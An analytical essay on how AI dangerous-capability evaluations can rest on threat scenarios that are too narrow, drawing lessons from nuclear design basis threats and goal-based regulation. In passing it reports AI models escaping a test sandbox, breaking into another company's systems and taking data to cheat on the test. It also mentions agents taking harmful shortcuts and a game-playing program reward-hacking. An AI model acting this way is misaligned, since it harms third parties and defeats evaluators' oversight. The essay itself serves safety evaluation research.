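# Over-specified threat scenarios in AI safety testing: assessments tied to a single attack route

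## What it means for a threat scenario to be too narrow

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could do something seriously harmful or help a person do it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers run these tests on their most capable models. Each also publishes a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities the company tests for and what it does when they appear. The harms include biological and chemical attacks, intrusions into computer networks, and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions.

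Because evaluators can't stage a real attack to see whether a model would help with it, they start from a threat model, a stated account of who could cause which harm, with what resources, and by what route. From this they draw a threat scenario, a concrete instance of the threat model detailed enough to build a test on. The scenario is over-specified when it fixes details that the harm does not depend on. A model can then pass the test but still be able to help an attacker who takes a slightly different route to the same harm.

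### The parts of a scenario

A full scenario has an actor, the actor's resources, a route, a target and a harm.

The actor is whoever would do the damage. For cyberattacks, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, recommend a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from amateur hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The actor can also be an AI agent, as in *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of simulated tasks in which the agent may take a harmful shortcut to its goal when time or resources are short. Something close to this has since happened outside a simulation. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, broken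 into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and taken information that helped them cheat on the test. A scenario that treats the model only as a tool for human attackers does not cover such an event.

Resources are what the actor has before getting any help from the AI system. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) divides them into technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. CSIS compares them to the rungs of a ladder that the actor has already built. AI supplies some of the missing rungs, and the harm becomes feasible once the ladder is tall enough. The same model can therefore make little difference to a novice without a laboratory but a large difference to a trained team that lacks only one piece of expertise.

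The route is the sequence of steps from intention to harm, the target is whoever or whatever suffers the harm, and the harm is the outcome, preferably with its size stated. Guidance differs on how to divide up these elements. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to list the actors, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how the model's capabilities are relevant to each task, and the harms. It adds that one capability may belong to several scenarios, since a criminal organisation and a state would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways.

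Murray and colleagues combine actors, targets and types of attack into 560 possible scenarios for cyber risk alone, without yet describing the steps of any attack route.

### From scenario to result

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the four steps of an evaluation of an existing model:

1. List the threats, meaning the ways in which the system could cause harm.
2. Design proxy tasks, which are safe or cheap tasks whose results stand in for ability at the dangerous ones.
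3. Try to get the model to do the proxy tasks.
4. Act on the result, for instance by withholding the model if it succeeds.

One threat scenario is a criminal group that wants to break into a hospital's network. The evaluators cannot attack a hospital, so they set up a practice machine with a hidden flaw and instruct the model to find a way in. They give the model tools, vary the instructions and count its successes. If the model succeeds often enough, the developer adds safeguards or delays the release.

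The effort put into the third step can change the answer completely. In a second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

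However, more effort at the third step cannot make up for an omission at the first. If the list of threats leaves out a route, no proxy task covers it, and nobody tries to get the model to take it. Yet the procedure assumes that a model that fails the proxy tasks is unlikely to be dangerous. Success on a task shows that the model has at least the ability it displayed, but failure is reassuring only about the routes the scenario covers.

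### Too vague to fail, too narrow to trust

Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a house is hard to burgle, and sends an inspector to check that it is "reasonably secure". Almost any finding fits that phrase, so the house can hardly fail. An owner who wants the policy can argue that a loose window catch is reasonable in a quiet street.

The insurer then tries to be precise by giving one person with hand tools ten minutes to pick the lock on the front door. Two inspectors would probably agree on the result, but the house can now pass even with the kitchen window open.

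Both faults occur in AI evaluation. On the vague side, Murray and colleagues object to risk assessments that predict a "significant" increase in harm, because hardly any later evidence could prove such a forecast wrong. Reviewers could check a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage against the following years' losses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) contains a similar criticism of a developer that promised a "compelling case" that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threats. The developer's framework did not explain how the developer would make that case or identify the obstacles that matter, and it scored 25% for the precision of its method.

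The quality of a scenario depends more on which details it includes than on how many. One way to find the details that belong is to change each in turn and check whether the harm still occurs. If the burglar enters through a window instead of the front door, the burglary still happens, so the door is incidental. If the intruder is a locksmith instead of a clumsy teenager, the test result may well reverse, so the scenario has to specify the intruder's skill, and the insurer has to say which intruder the result covers.

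Whether a scenario is over-specified also depends on the conclusion that someone draws from it. Testing a house's front-door lock can show that the lock works, but an insurer should not conclude from it that the house is secure. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that developers should infer nothing about a model beyond the specific tests if they cannot justify the assumptions behind an evaluation, including the assumption that they have considered all the relevant threats.

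### Three kinds of damage

**Missed substitute routes.** A substitute route is a different sequence of steps to the same harmful outcome. Barnett and Thiergart point out that an unanticipated substitute route undermines the safety argument, because a model can fail the proxy task and still do the harm. They think evaluators could in principle close this gap for human misuse if they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no way to close it at present for AI systems that act on their own, because such a system may notice routes that no human has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart argue from the logic of testing and do not measure how often routes are missed, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers of one developer's published safety argument found plausible routes to severe harm that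 the argument had not covered.

A threat scenario is too narrow if its grading rejects a method that works. A home security test that only checks whether the lock was picked will miss a burglar who gets in with the spare key under the mat. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes three ways to grade a model's work, which differ in how prone they are to this error. Comparing the work with a known correct answer is simple and unambiguous, but the Institute notes that this suits only certain questions. An expert can use a rubric to judge whether the output would be useful to a malicious actor, and can give credit for an unexpected method if the rubric allows it. A grader can also check the effect, such as whether the software passes its tests or whether physical measurements show that a laboratory procedure worked.

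Grading by effect is the least likely of these to penalise an unfamiliar method. This matters in a dangerous capability evaluation, where a grader that recognises only the expected method tends to make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. But grading by effect can't distinguish a model that copied a solution from one that worked it out, because both produce the same correct submission, as OpenAI's episode with Hugging Face illustrates.

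According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), frontier safety frameworks often rely on static benchmarks to trigger protective measures at preset thresholds. A developer can then comply in full without examining anything the benchmark leaves out, much as a homeowner who knows what the inspector checks can fit an expensive lock to the front door and leave the window as it was. This can happen without bad faith when a team is working through a list to meet a deadline.

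The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is evidently meant to guard against this danger. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* states that signatories should read every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. It also calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an "appropriate" level of detail, and requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. These provisions make it harder for a developer to follow the wording while ignoring the purpose. They also bring back some of the vagueness that precise requirements are meant to remove, because a developer and a regulator can disagree in good faith about what is appropriate.

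### Why evaluators narrow scenarios anyway

Evaluators mostly know all this, and they narrow their scenarios for reasons that are hard to dismiss.

Cost is the main constraint for most evaluators. No team can build 560 tests, so Murray and colleagues shorten their list using plausibility and historical data, keeping the kinds of attack that have been prevalent. They add some novel elements to offset that method's bias towards the past. They also rely on benchmarks, which are cheap to run on many models. Exercises in which experts attack a system, and studies that compare people with and without AI help, give richer evidence but cost much more, and their results go out of date when the next model arrives. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests starting with inexpensive automated tests and moving to costlier ones if the results are inconclusive or point to a risk. This saves a good deal of money,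 but a route that the cheap tests do not cover may never be tested at the expensive stage.

The need for repeatable tests also favours narrow scenarios. The Institute wants developers to describe each evaluation in enough detail for others to reproduce it, which is easier when the tasks, tools and scoring stay fixed. Murray and colleagues exclude benchmarks that use another AI system for grading, because a change to that system would invalidate earlier results. A fixed test also lets evaluators compare models. If one model solves 20% of a set of problems and its successor solves 60%, the two models differ in some way, whatever the problems omit. The weakness, as Barnett and Thiergart note, is that such a score predicts performance on further questions from the same set, but real attackers do not take their tasks from a standard set.

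Secrecy also narrows scenarios, though less visibly. A complete and realistic account of how to cause mass casualties would help attackers, so the U.S. AI Safety Institute allows developers to share sensitive details only with national security authorities. It also describes safe substitutes, such as work with a harmless biological agent that resembles a dangerous one. Governments also classify much of what they know about capable adversaries, so developers may have to guess what resources the actor in their scenario has. Outsiders who see only a summary are unlikely to notice a missing attack route.

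For accountability, a regulator or a company's own board also needs to be able to say that a model has crossed a line. The European Commission's chapter calls for developers to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart, who are otherwise sceptical of what evaluations can establish, accept that results give people on different sides of a policy debate a shared point of reference. An open-ended search for danger serves these purposes badly, because two competent teams may search differently and neither can show that it has finished.

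Detail also has analytical benefits, and Murray and colleagues, who had to decide how finely to divide their own cyber scenarios, give the fullest account of the trade-off. Small steps are easier for experts to estimate and to match to a benchmark, and they show where a safeguard would do most good. But each division forces the modeller to name a specific pathway, and the named pathways will miss some real ones. An expert estimating whether a state could gain access to a network may be allowing, half-consciously, for a dozen methods. If the same expert is asked about only one method, the estimate leaves out the rest. The group's rule is to stop dividing a step when the choice of sub-steps would introduce more error than it removes. The rule is a judgement from practice, and each modeller still has to decide when that point has been reached.

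Four approaches differ on how specific a threat scenario should be. One is to fix a single adversary in an official description and require every site to defeat it, as nuclear security regulators do. Another is to state the goal and leave the developer to argue, with evidence, that its system meets it. A third is to list the attack routes as fully as possible and record which ones the tests have covered. The last is to test what can be measured now, on the grounds that a partial result is more useful than a complete scenario that nobody can run.

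## Fixing one adversary to test against: the design basis threat in nuclear security

A design basis threat is the official description of the adversary that a nuclear site must be able to defeat. It specifies the number of attackers, how well trained they are, their weapons and vehicles, and whether an insider is helping them. The operator designs its fences, alarms and guard force to defeat that adversary, and the regulator tests the site against it. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial nuclear plants, issued its first design basis threat in the late 1970s. According to the NRC's *Threat Assessment*, the agency has two, one for sabotage that would release radiation and one for theft of material that could be used in a weapon.

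### The case for a fixed adversary

A written description of the adversary limits what a plant's owner must defend against. To take an invented example, if the adversary is six people with rifles and a van, the owner can work out how long they would need to get through the fence and how many guards must be in place by then. A law that told the owner only to keep the plant "secure against terrorists" would be as vague as an insurer's demand for a "reasonably secure" house. It would also give the owner no point at which to stop spending, because a critic can always imagine one more attacker or a larger bomb.

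*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, shows that a plant can also fail. It describes a site whose defences looked impressive, with cameras, bullet-resistant guard posts and a ring of concrete blocks and boulders. The NRC staged three mock attacks there. In each, some or all of the attackers got into the protected area, and in two they may have reached equipment whose loss would release radiation. The NRC immediately ordered more security equipment and kept its inspectors on site until the owner had installed it. The site passed a second round six months later, after the owner had spent, by its own account, $37 million.

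Fixing the adversary also divides the work of protection between the plant's operator and the state. The plant's guards are private employees who cannot patrol the skies or fight a foreign army. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, advises each state to choose a level of adversary capability above which the state has the main responsibility for protection. Adversaries above that level are called "beyond the design basis". The state has to plan for them, though the operator may still have to help.

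### From intelligence to a mock attack

The IAEA's process starts with a national threat assessment, in which intelligence services, police, the armed forces and the regulator pool what they know about people who might attack a nuclear site or steal from it. The IAEA lists twenty attributes to consider, including the attackers' numbers, weapons, funding, computer skills, local sympathisers and willingness to die. It wants assessors to include credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, since defences designed only for known threats may not work against later ones. At this stage the assessors describe adversaries but not specific attacks.

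The responsible authority then turns the assessment into a design basis threat. It drops adversaries who could not cause unacceptable harm, and it may drop those who have neither the motive nor the intention to cause it. It may not drop an adversary on the grounds that existing fences and guards would stop him, since an operator could later remove any measure that the design basis threat does not require. The authority sorts the remaining adversaries into types and gives each type attributes that could realistically occur together, so it cannot just combine the worst features of every group in the assessment. It then considers policy. Caution about gaps in the intelligence tends to raise the adversary's assumed strength, while concern about cost tends to lower it. Finally, the authority adjusts the description to the site, consults the other parties and issues it.

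The IAEA's model document is a form with blanks for the number of attackers, whether they want to steal or to sabotage, whether they rely on stealth or force, whether they approach by air, road, rail, water or underground, and whether an insider takes an active part. It has no blank for the order of the attackers' actions. A design basis threat therefore fixes the actor, the actor's resources and the harm, but leaves most of the route open.

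The operator works with the regulator to develop scenarios for how the adversary in the design basis threat could attack. These should include all credible combinations of the adversary's listed attributes, such as an insider who works with outsiders, or a computer intrusion that disables alarms before an armed assault. Each scenario gives the attackers' likely path, how long each barrier would delay them and the chance that a sensor would detect them. The operator designs its defences around these scenarios and describes those defences in a security plan, which the regulator evaluates.

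In the United States, the NRC tests plant security through force-on-force inspections, which typically include three mock attacks over three days, according to GAO. A professional team tries to reach a "target set", the smallest group of equipment that an attacker would have to disable to cause a release of radiation. According to the NRC's commissioners, guards do not have to defeat the attackers in a military sense, only keep them from destroying that equipment. Because the outcome depends on whether the equipment is protected, the team can win by a route that the plant's designers never considered, as long as it keeps to the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat.

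The state also has to keep the design basis threat up to date. The IAEA suggests reviewing it every 12 to 18 months, and also after an attack anywhere that changes the assessment of the threat. It recommends alert levels with extra measures that the authorities have planned in advance, so that operators can respond to a sudden warning without waiting for a new design basis threat.

### When the operator never sees the adversary

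The IAEA offers a looser alternative, the representative threat statement, for sites where an attack would do less damage. The authorities prepare it in much the same way, but less rigorously at each step, and do not tailor it to a particular site. The regulator then works out the attack scenarios itself, decides which measures would stop them and orders every operator in the category to install those measures. A hospital with a strong radioactive source might receive detailed rules about locks and alarms without learning what kind of thief the regulator designed them to stop.

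A design basis threat describes the adversary exactly and leaves the operator to choose how to stop him. A representative threat statement is only approximate, so the regulator adds prescriptive rules that tell the operator exactly what to do. A hospital that follows these rules doesn't need threat analysts, but it may still have a weak point that general rules don't mention, such as an unusual loading bay. The IAEA concedes that a design basis threat requires more money and competence from both the operator and the regulator.

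The agency recommends a design basis threat wherever theft or sabotage could have severe consequences. It also suggests considering one where the consequences would be less severe, if the state knows of someone who intends to attack, knows of a highly capable group whose intentions are unclear, or has too little reliable intelligence. Poor intelligence is probably on the list because a state that cannot rule out much needs more assurance, and defences built for one site and tested against a stated adversary provide more than general rules do.

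### The American adversary since 2001

GAO reports that the NRC had revised its design basis threat for power plants twice by 2006. It added a vehicle bomb after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant the same year. In April 2003, in response to the September 2001 attacks, it increased the number of attackers, expanded the list of weapons and enlarged the vehicle bomb. NRC analysts had been reviewing the threat twice a year, but both revisions came after an attack had shown the need. The industry estimated that it had spent more than $1.2 billion on new security measures across 65 sites since September 2001.

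The analysts had little direct evidence, because most terrorist attacks had happened abroad and hardly any intelligence concerned nuclear plants. They based the number of attackers on the known sizes of terrorist cells. Several cells had acted together in September 2001, but the analysts judged that several cells would not necessarily attack the same plant. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that they had no information contradicting this judgement, but pointed out how uncertain it was.

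Congress then required the NRC, in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, to consider 12 factors in a new rule. These included large explosive devices, attackers with a sophisticated knowledge of how a plant operates, and attacks on shipments of spent fuel (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The draft rule added boats, a wider range of land vehicles, and a vehicle bomb timed to coincide with another assault (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The final rule, which the NRC adopted in 2007, left out a deliberate attack by aircraft, the method the hijackers used in 2001.

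The commissioners based their reasoning on which threats were the operator's responsibility and which were the state's. In 2003 they had said that private guards could not reasonably defend a plant against an attack from the air, and that this was mainly the federal government's job. Plants still had to take readily available measures to limit the damage from such an attack. A 1967 rule also excused plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". NRC officials told GAO that the rule was meant to address the possibility of a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida.

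It is hard to argue that a power company should shoot down airliners. But if the government takes responsibility for the stronger adversary, somebody has to check that the government is ready, and the sites' own inspections could not do that. The mock attacks tested only the company's part of the defense. Sites went through the steps of alerting the local police and other agencies, but the exercises did not directly test how those agencies would respond. The Department of Homeland Security had begun separate reviews of security "outside the fence" and had completed 14 by December 2005.

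### Who chose the adversary's weapons

GAO judged the NRC's 2003 process generally logical and well defined. Its main criticism was that judgements about terrorists became mixed with judgements about cost. In January 2003 the analysts sent a draft to the industry and other interested parties, and kept assessing intelligence while the comments came in. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons and to a violent insider. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would initially cost $1 million to $7 million per site. It also argued that some sites had too little land to keep a large bomb at a safe distance.

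The analysts reduced the bomb to the size the Institute had proposed and removed some of the weapons, but they kept the insider. The commissioners then removed two more weapons that the analysts had wanted to include. One had been found in weapons caches in the United States, and the other had appeared in captured terrorist training videos.

GAO found that the process created the appearance of industry influence and raised the possibility that the influence was real, because the analysts had made changes the industry wanted although the intelligence had not changed. It did not conclude that the industry had dictated these changes. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, presenting the GAO report as confirmation that the industry had inappropriately influenced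 the NRC.

NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. They said they had combined the two tasks to speed up the revision after the 2001 attacks. GAO accepted that the commissioners may consider what a private force can reasonably do, but wanted them to write down their criteria. The officials answered that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion, and that the commissioners had already given their reasons in the voting records. In those records, one commissioner described the two weapons as typical of an enemy of the United States, and another wanted the staff to assess whether a private force could reasonably defend against them. According to GAO's record of its recommendations, the NRC later assigned industry comments to staff outside its threat assessment branch.

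A comparison with the Department of Energy supports the auditors. The department has its own design basis threat for those of its sites where terrorists might try to release radiation. The two agencies used similar intelligence about the size of terrorist cells and vehicle bombs, yet the department's threat included weapons that the NRC's did not. The NRC objected to comparisons with nuclear weapons sites, where an attack could have far worse consequences, but that objection does not apply to the department's sabotage standard, which covers facilities comparable to power plants.

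The official adversary therefore partly reflects what plants can afford. This influence of cost is legitimate, and the IAEA's procedure provides for it, but it can mislead anyone who takes the design basis threat as an estimate of the strongest plausible attacker. The public cannot easily correct the mistake, because the NRC keeps the details secret to avoid helping attackers.

### What a passed inspection shows

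GAO concluded that because plants design their security around the official adversary, their ability to resist a real attack depends on how closely the attackers resemble that adversary. In two of the mock attacks at the site that failed them, guards left their outer posts once they had accounted for as many attackers as the design basis threat specifies. Those posts covered a breach in the perimeter, so one more attacker could have found it unguarded. The NRC had chosen the number so that plants would know how strong a defence to build, but the guards treated it as the number of attackers they actually faced. An attacker who learned the official description would have reason to bring whatever it omits, though whether attackers really adapt in this way is an empirical question.

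The exercises also gave the defenders advantages that a real attack would not. Sites had 8 to 12 weeks' notice of an inspection, and the attack usually began soon after the agreed period started. At one site, an employee's gestures during a safety check may have shown the guards which targets would be attacked that evening. Each exercise ended as soon as the guards stopped the attack, so stopping it early left the inner defences untested. NRC officials answered that the attackers sometimes waited longer, that the agency had tightened its procedures for safety checks, and that testing the inner layers was worth considering.

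The commission also approved optional exercises with a stronger adversary than the design basis threat, for sites that had clearly defeated the first two mock attacks. Such an exercise can show whether a defence weakens gradually or collapses when the adversary becomes a little stronger. But only the best performers were eligible, so the exercises could reveal nothing about the sites whose defences were most likely to collapse.

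The intrusion at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee in July 2012 raises a different doubt, because the site had been regarded as one of the Department of Energy's better performers. Y-12 stores highly enriched uranium for the American weapons programme, and the department, not the NRC, oversees its security. Three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences before dawn and reached the outer wall of the uranium store. The department's inspector general later found that guards had responded badly to alarms, that important security equipment was not working, and that federal overseers had missed the warning signs.

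The intrusion undermines an assumption behind the whole method, that a site able to stop a strong attacker can stop every weaker one. The activists were unarmed and far weaker than the adversary such a site prepares for, so the intrusion does not show that the official adversary was too narrow. The assumption holds only if the cameras work and the guards take alarms seriously on an ordinary night, and an inspection the site has weeks to prepare for is a poor measure of either. One intrusion cannot show how often inspections mislead, and the activists never got inside the building.

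The Department of Energy had also looked for ways to improve on the design basis threat. It asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, whether methods based on risk, including probabilities, could help protect the weapons complex (National Academies, *Appendix A*). The committee's 2011 report advised against trying to quantify the risks more precisely. It found no comprehensive analytical basis for listing the strategies that a creative adversary might use, or for assigning probabilities to them. Operators face a similar problem when they write scenarios, since they cannot show that their list of "all credible combinations" is complete.

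### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. The revised security rules were to impose fewer unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the agency dropped three planned rules for securing spent fuel and a waste repository, partly because the order had changed its priorities.

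The mock attacks also changed. An April 2026 fact sheet from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) describes a process in which plants use more of their own resources to develop the exercise scenarios, while the agency keeps the power to review and approve them. The agency presents this as a better use of resources. Because it also gives plants a larger role in designing their own tests, the people who help write a scenario need to be kept strictly separate from the guards who will face it.

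The largest change is still a proposal. In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* set out a shift from prescriptive rules to performance-based criteria, with comments due by 27 July. The agency expects net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, nearly all of it for the industry. In *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that the existing regulations reflect the threats and technologies of the past.

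In principle, performance-based criteria suit a design basis threat, which tells an operator whom to stop but not how. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that the proposal would also weaken what operators have to achieve. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, says that guards would no longer have to prevent attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and that owners could dismiss their armed response forces and rely on local police. He does welcome stricter protection for certain fuels that could be useful in a weapon. The NRC maintains that plants would remain protected against credible threats.

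If Lyman's reading is right, the proposal could weaken security without changing the description of the adversary. The police would have to stop the same attackers, and the operator would meet its duty with less protection. Fixing the adversary prevents a standard from being weakened only if the required result and the division of responsibility are fixed too.

### Tripwires for AI models

The closest counterpart in AI is the if-then commitment. The developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying the model if they are not ready. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls this capability a tripwire. Its main example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one. The developer could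 then deploy the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It would also have to store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

The case for these commitments resembles the case for a design basis threat. People who expect the capability soon and people who doubt it will ever arrive can accept the same commitment, because the doubters expect it to require little beyond the testing. Developers learn which safeguards they will need and can start on them early, and evaluators learn what their tests should detect.

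All this depends on how precise the tripwire is. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, observes that the thresholds companies had at the time left much room for interpretation. OpenAI's, for instance, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance". The companies have since revised their thresholds. He considers such vagueness workable while models fail easy tests, since they are then far from the threshold on almost any reading. Once models pass the easy tests, evaluators need to know how much harder the next ones should be.

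Karnofsky therefore asks that a tripwire be clear enough to guide the design of a demanding test. It should also rest on a plausible threat model, require safeguards that are hard to put in place, and describe a capability that might emerge fairly soon. The potential damage should be very high, by which he means a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. His six candidates include helping a non-expert produce and release a chemical or biological weapon, greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state, and automating AI research itself. He offers them as a sketch that further analysis may overturn.

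Karnofsky pairs the tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that are practical to run. In one, the model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. Because this is slow and expensive, evaluators would mostly use cheaper tests of abilities that the full task requires. A model that fails one of these would presumably fail the limit eval too. A model that passes the limit eval may still be unable to cause harm in the real world, but no practical test could show that, so he thinks developers should then act as if the danger were real.

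The analogy with nuclear security is weaker on who writes the standard. The NRC is a public body with access to intelligence, and GAO still had concerns about the industry's influence on its design basis threat. Most AI tripwires have come from the companies that would have to follow them, and Karnofsky notes that these companies gave little explanation of how they chose the tripwires. He does not blame them, because a thorough analysis could have taken years while models kept improving. The companies do publish their thresholds, so outsiders can criticise the wording, which they cannot do with the details of the NRC's design basis threat.

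The main difference is that a nuclear plant has a single physical perimeter and a limited set of vital equipment. Attackers who find an unexpected way in still have to reach that equipment, so guards near it protect against routes that nobody has listed. A general-purpose model has no such perimeter. Someone who uses it to help make a weapon does the dangerous work elsewhere, with materials and other sources of advice that the developer never sees, and another person may use the same model for a different harm altogether. There is also no boundary where the state can take over when the adversary becomes too strong for the company. The stored weights are an exception because they sit on particular computers that a developer can guard against a specified thief, and a design basis threat would suit that task well.

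When a model fails one of the cheaper tests for misuse, Karnofsky's inference that it is safe is sound if every route to the harm requires the ability tested. At a nuclear plant, the site's layout helps show which points every attacker must pass. A model has no such perimeter, so evaluators have to show by argument that no substitute route avoids that ability.

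## Stating the goal and asking for an argument: goal-based regulation and safety cases

One way to get such an argument is to require the developer to make it. Unlike a prescriptive rule, which fixes what a company must do or test, a goal-based rule states the result and lets the company choose the means. The company then has to satisfy a regulator that it has achieved that result. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, illustrate the difference with driving. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is what they call a principle. Similarly, an AI law could require developers to follow a particular test protocol, or require their systems to be "safe and secure".

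The case for regulating by goal is strongest where nobody can list all the routes to harm. Suppose the law requires a model to fail a fixed set of hacking exercises. If criminals then use the model to break into a hospital's network by a method the exercises left out, the developer has still obeyed the law. A law requiring that the model give criminals no substantial help in breaking into hospital networks would cover that method too. The regulator can set this goal without knowing the methods of attack, and the goal stays the same when the methods change. The developer, which usually knows the model best, is free to find a cheaper or better way to meet the goal than the regulator would have thought of.

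The drawback is that somebody has to judge whether the developer has met the goal, and competent people may disagree.

### How precise a rule should be

Lawyers were arguing about how precise rules should be long before anyone regulated AI. In the United States, judges faulted some federal agencies for vague standards and others for applying rigid rules without exceptions. The Administrative Conference of the United States generally favoured precision, and urged bodies as different as the parole commission and the banking regulators to write down the policies they were applying. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, which grew partly out of a report for the conference, Diver (1983) argued that "precision" combines several qualities that conflict.

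A rule is transparent if its words have a well-defined meaning that everyone concerned accepts. It is accessible if people can apply it to a real case without much difficulty. It is congruent if following it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted.

Diver's example is the retirement of airline pilots. The policymaker wants pilots to stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. One rule bars anyone over 60. It is easy to understand, but it grounds many fit pilots and may let some dangerous ones keep flying. Another bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", which sounds close to the aim but leaves each examiner to decide what is unreasonable. A third uses tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements, which might separate safe pilots from unsafe ones quite accurately but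 would be laborious to use.

Adding exceptions to the age rule doesn't solve the problem. Exempting pilots over 60 who are "reasonably healthy" makes the rule vague again, while exempting those who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying.

Writing a threat scenario involves the same choice. A fixed question set is like the age limit, and a ban on "serious" help to attackers is like the unreasonable-risk standard. The 560 cyber scenarios that Murray and colleagues listed are more like the tables. An over-specified scenario is transparent and easy to apply but not congruent.

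Diver also describes an experiment for comparing draft rules, in which a sample of the people who would use a rule apply it to hypothetical cases. Their agreement with the answers the rulemaker wanted measures congruence, their agreement with one another measures transparency, and the time they take measures accessibility. He considers these measures expensive and imperfect, but a regulator could try the experiment on a draft capability threshold by giving several evaluation teams the same test results and asking each whether the model has crossed the threshold.

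Diver proposed estimating the social costs and benefits of each wording and choosing the one with the greatest net benefit, so the right degree of precision depends on the subject. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) adds the question of when to work out what the law requires. A rule usually takes more work to create, because the lawmaker has to decide its content in advance. A standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, usually takes more work to apply, because each person has to work out what it requires and a court may have to do so again afterwards.

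A little algebra shows what follows from this. Let a rule cost *R* to write and *r* each time someone applies it, and let a standard cost *S* to write and *s* each time. Over *n* applications the rule is cheaper if

*R* + *nr* < *S* + *ns*, which means *n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

Suppose a testing rule costs $1 million to write and $1,000 to apply, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $50,000 to apply. The rule costs less in total from the nineteenth application. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and each releases a limited number a year, so it may be worth paying for the expensive judgement that a standard requires each time. If the rule goes out of date every year, the regulator has to spend $1 million a year rewriting it.

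However, Kaplow points out that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. A standard whose content is decided only after someone has acted gives them little guidance, and a court's judgement would come too late to prevent a catastrophe. Goal-based regulation of dangerous technology therefore usually needs a judgement before the activity begins.

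Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. The age limit for pilots is simple and the medical tables are complex, but the rulemaker fixes both in advance. A regulator that decides to write rules still has to decide how detailed to make them.

### When a legal proxy stops working

A prescriptive rule usually regulates an easily observed proxy for what the lawmaker cares about. Winter and Bullock study cases in which the proxy fails in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*. They borrow the idea from AI research, where rewarding a system for an imperfect measure of success may produce behaviour nobody wanted. For example, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The program learned to circle and collect bonuses repeatedly, which scored more than finishing the race.

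The 1967 Outer Space Treaty shows how lawmakers can write a rule around too narrow a route to harm. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a system that sent a missile onto an orbital path but brought it down before it completed a circuit. Winter and Bullock explain that an object is not "in orbit" until it has completed at least one circuit, so the system did not break the treaty. Yet it could strike the United States from space and avoid the existing early-warning radar, and the missile was no less dangerous for not completing a circuit. The United States extended its warning system, and in 1979 the two countries agreed on wording that covered such missiles.

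The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed because Congress wrote it around digital tape recorders, which its drafters expected to become a standard household appliance. The Act set detailed rules for devices that copied digital recordings, but its definition of a digital recording excluded anything stored on a computer hard drive. When the music industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the Act did not cover the player because it copied its files from a computer. The court acknowledged that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

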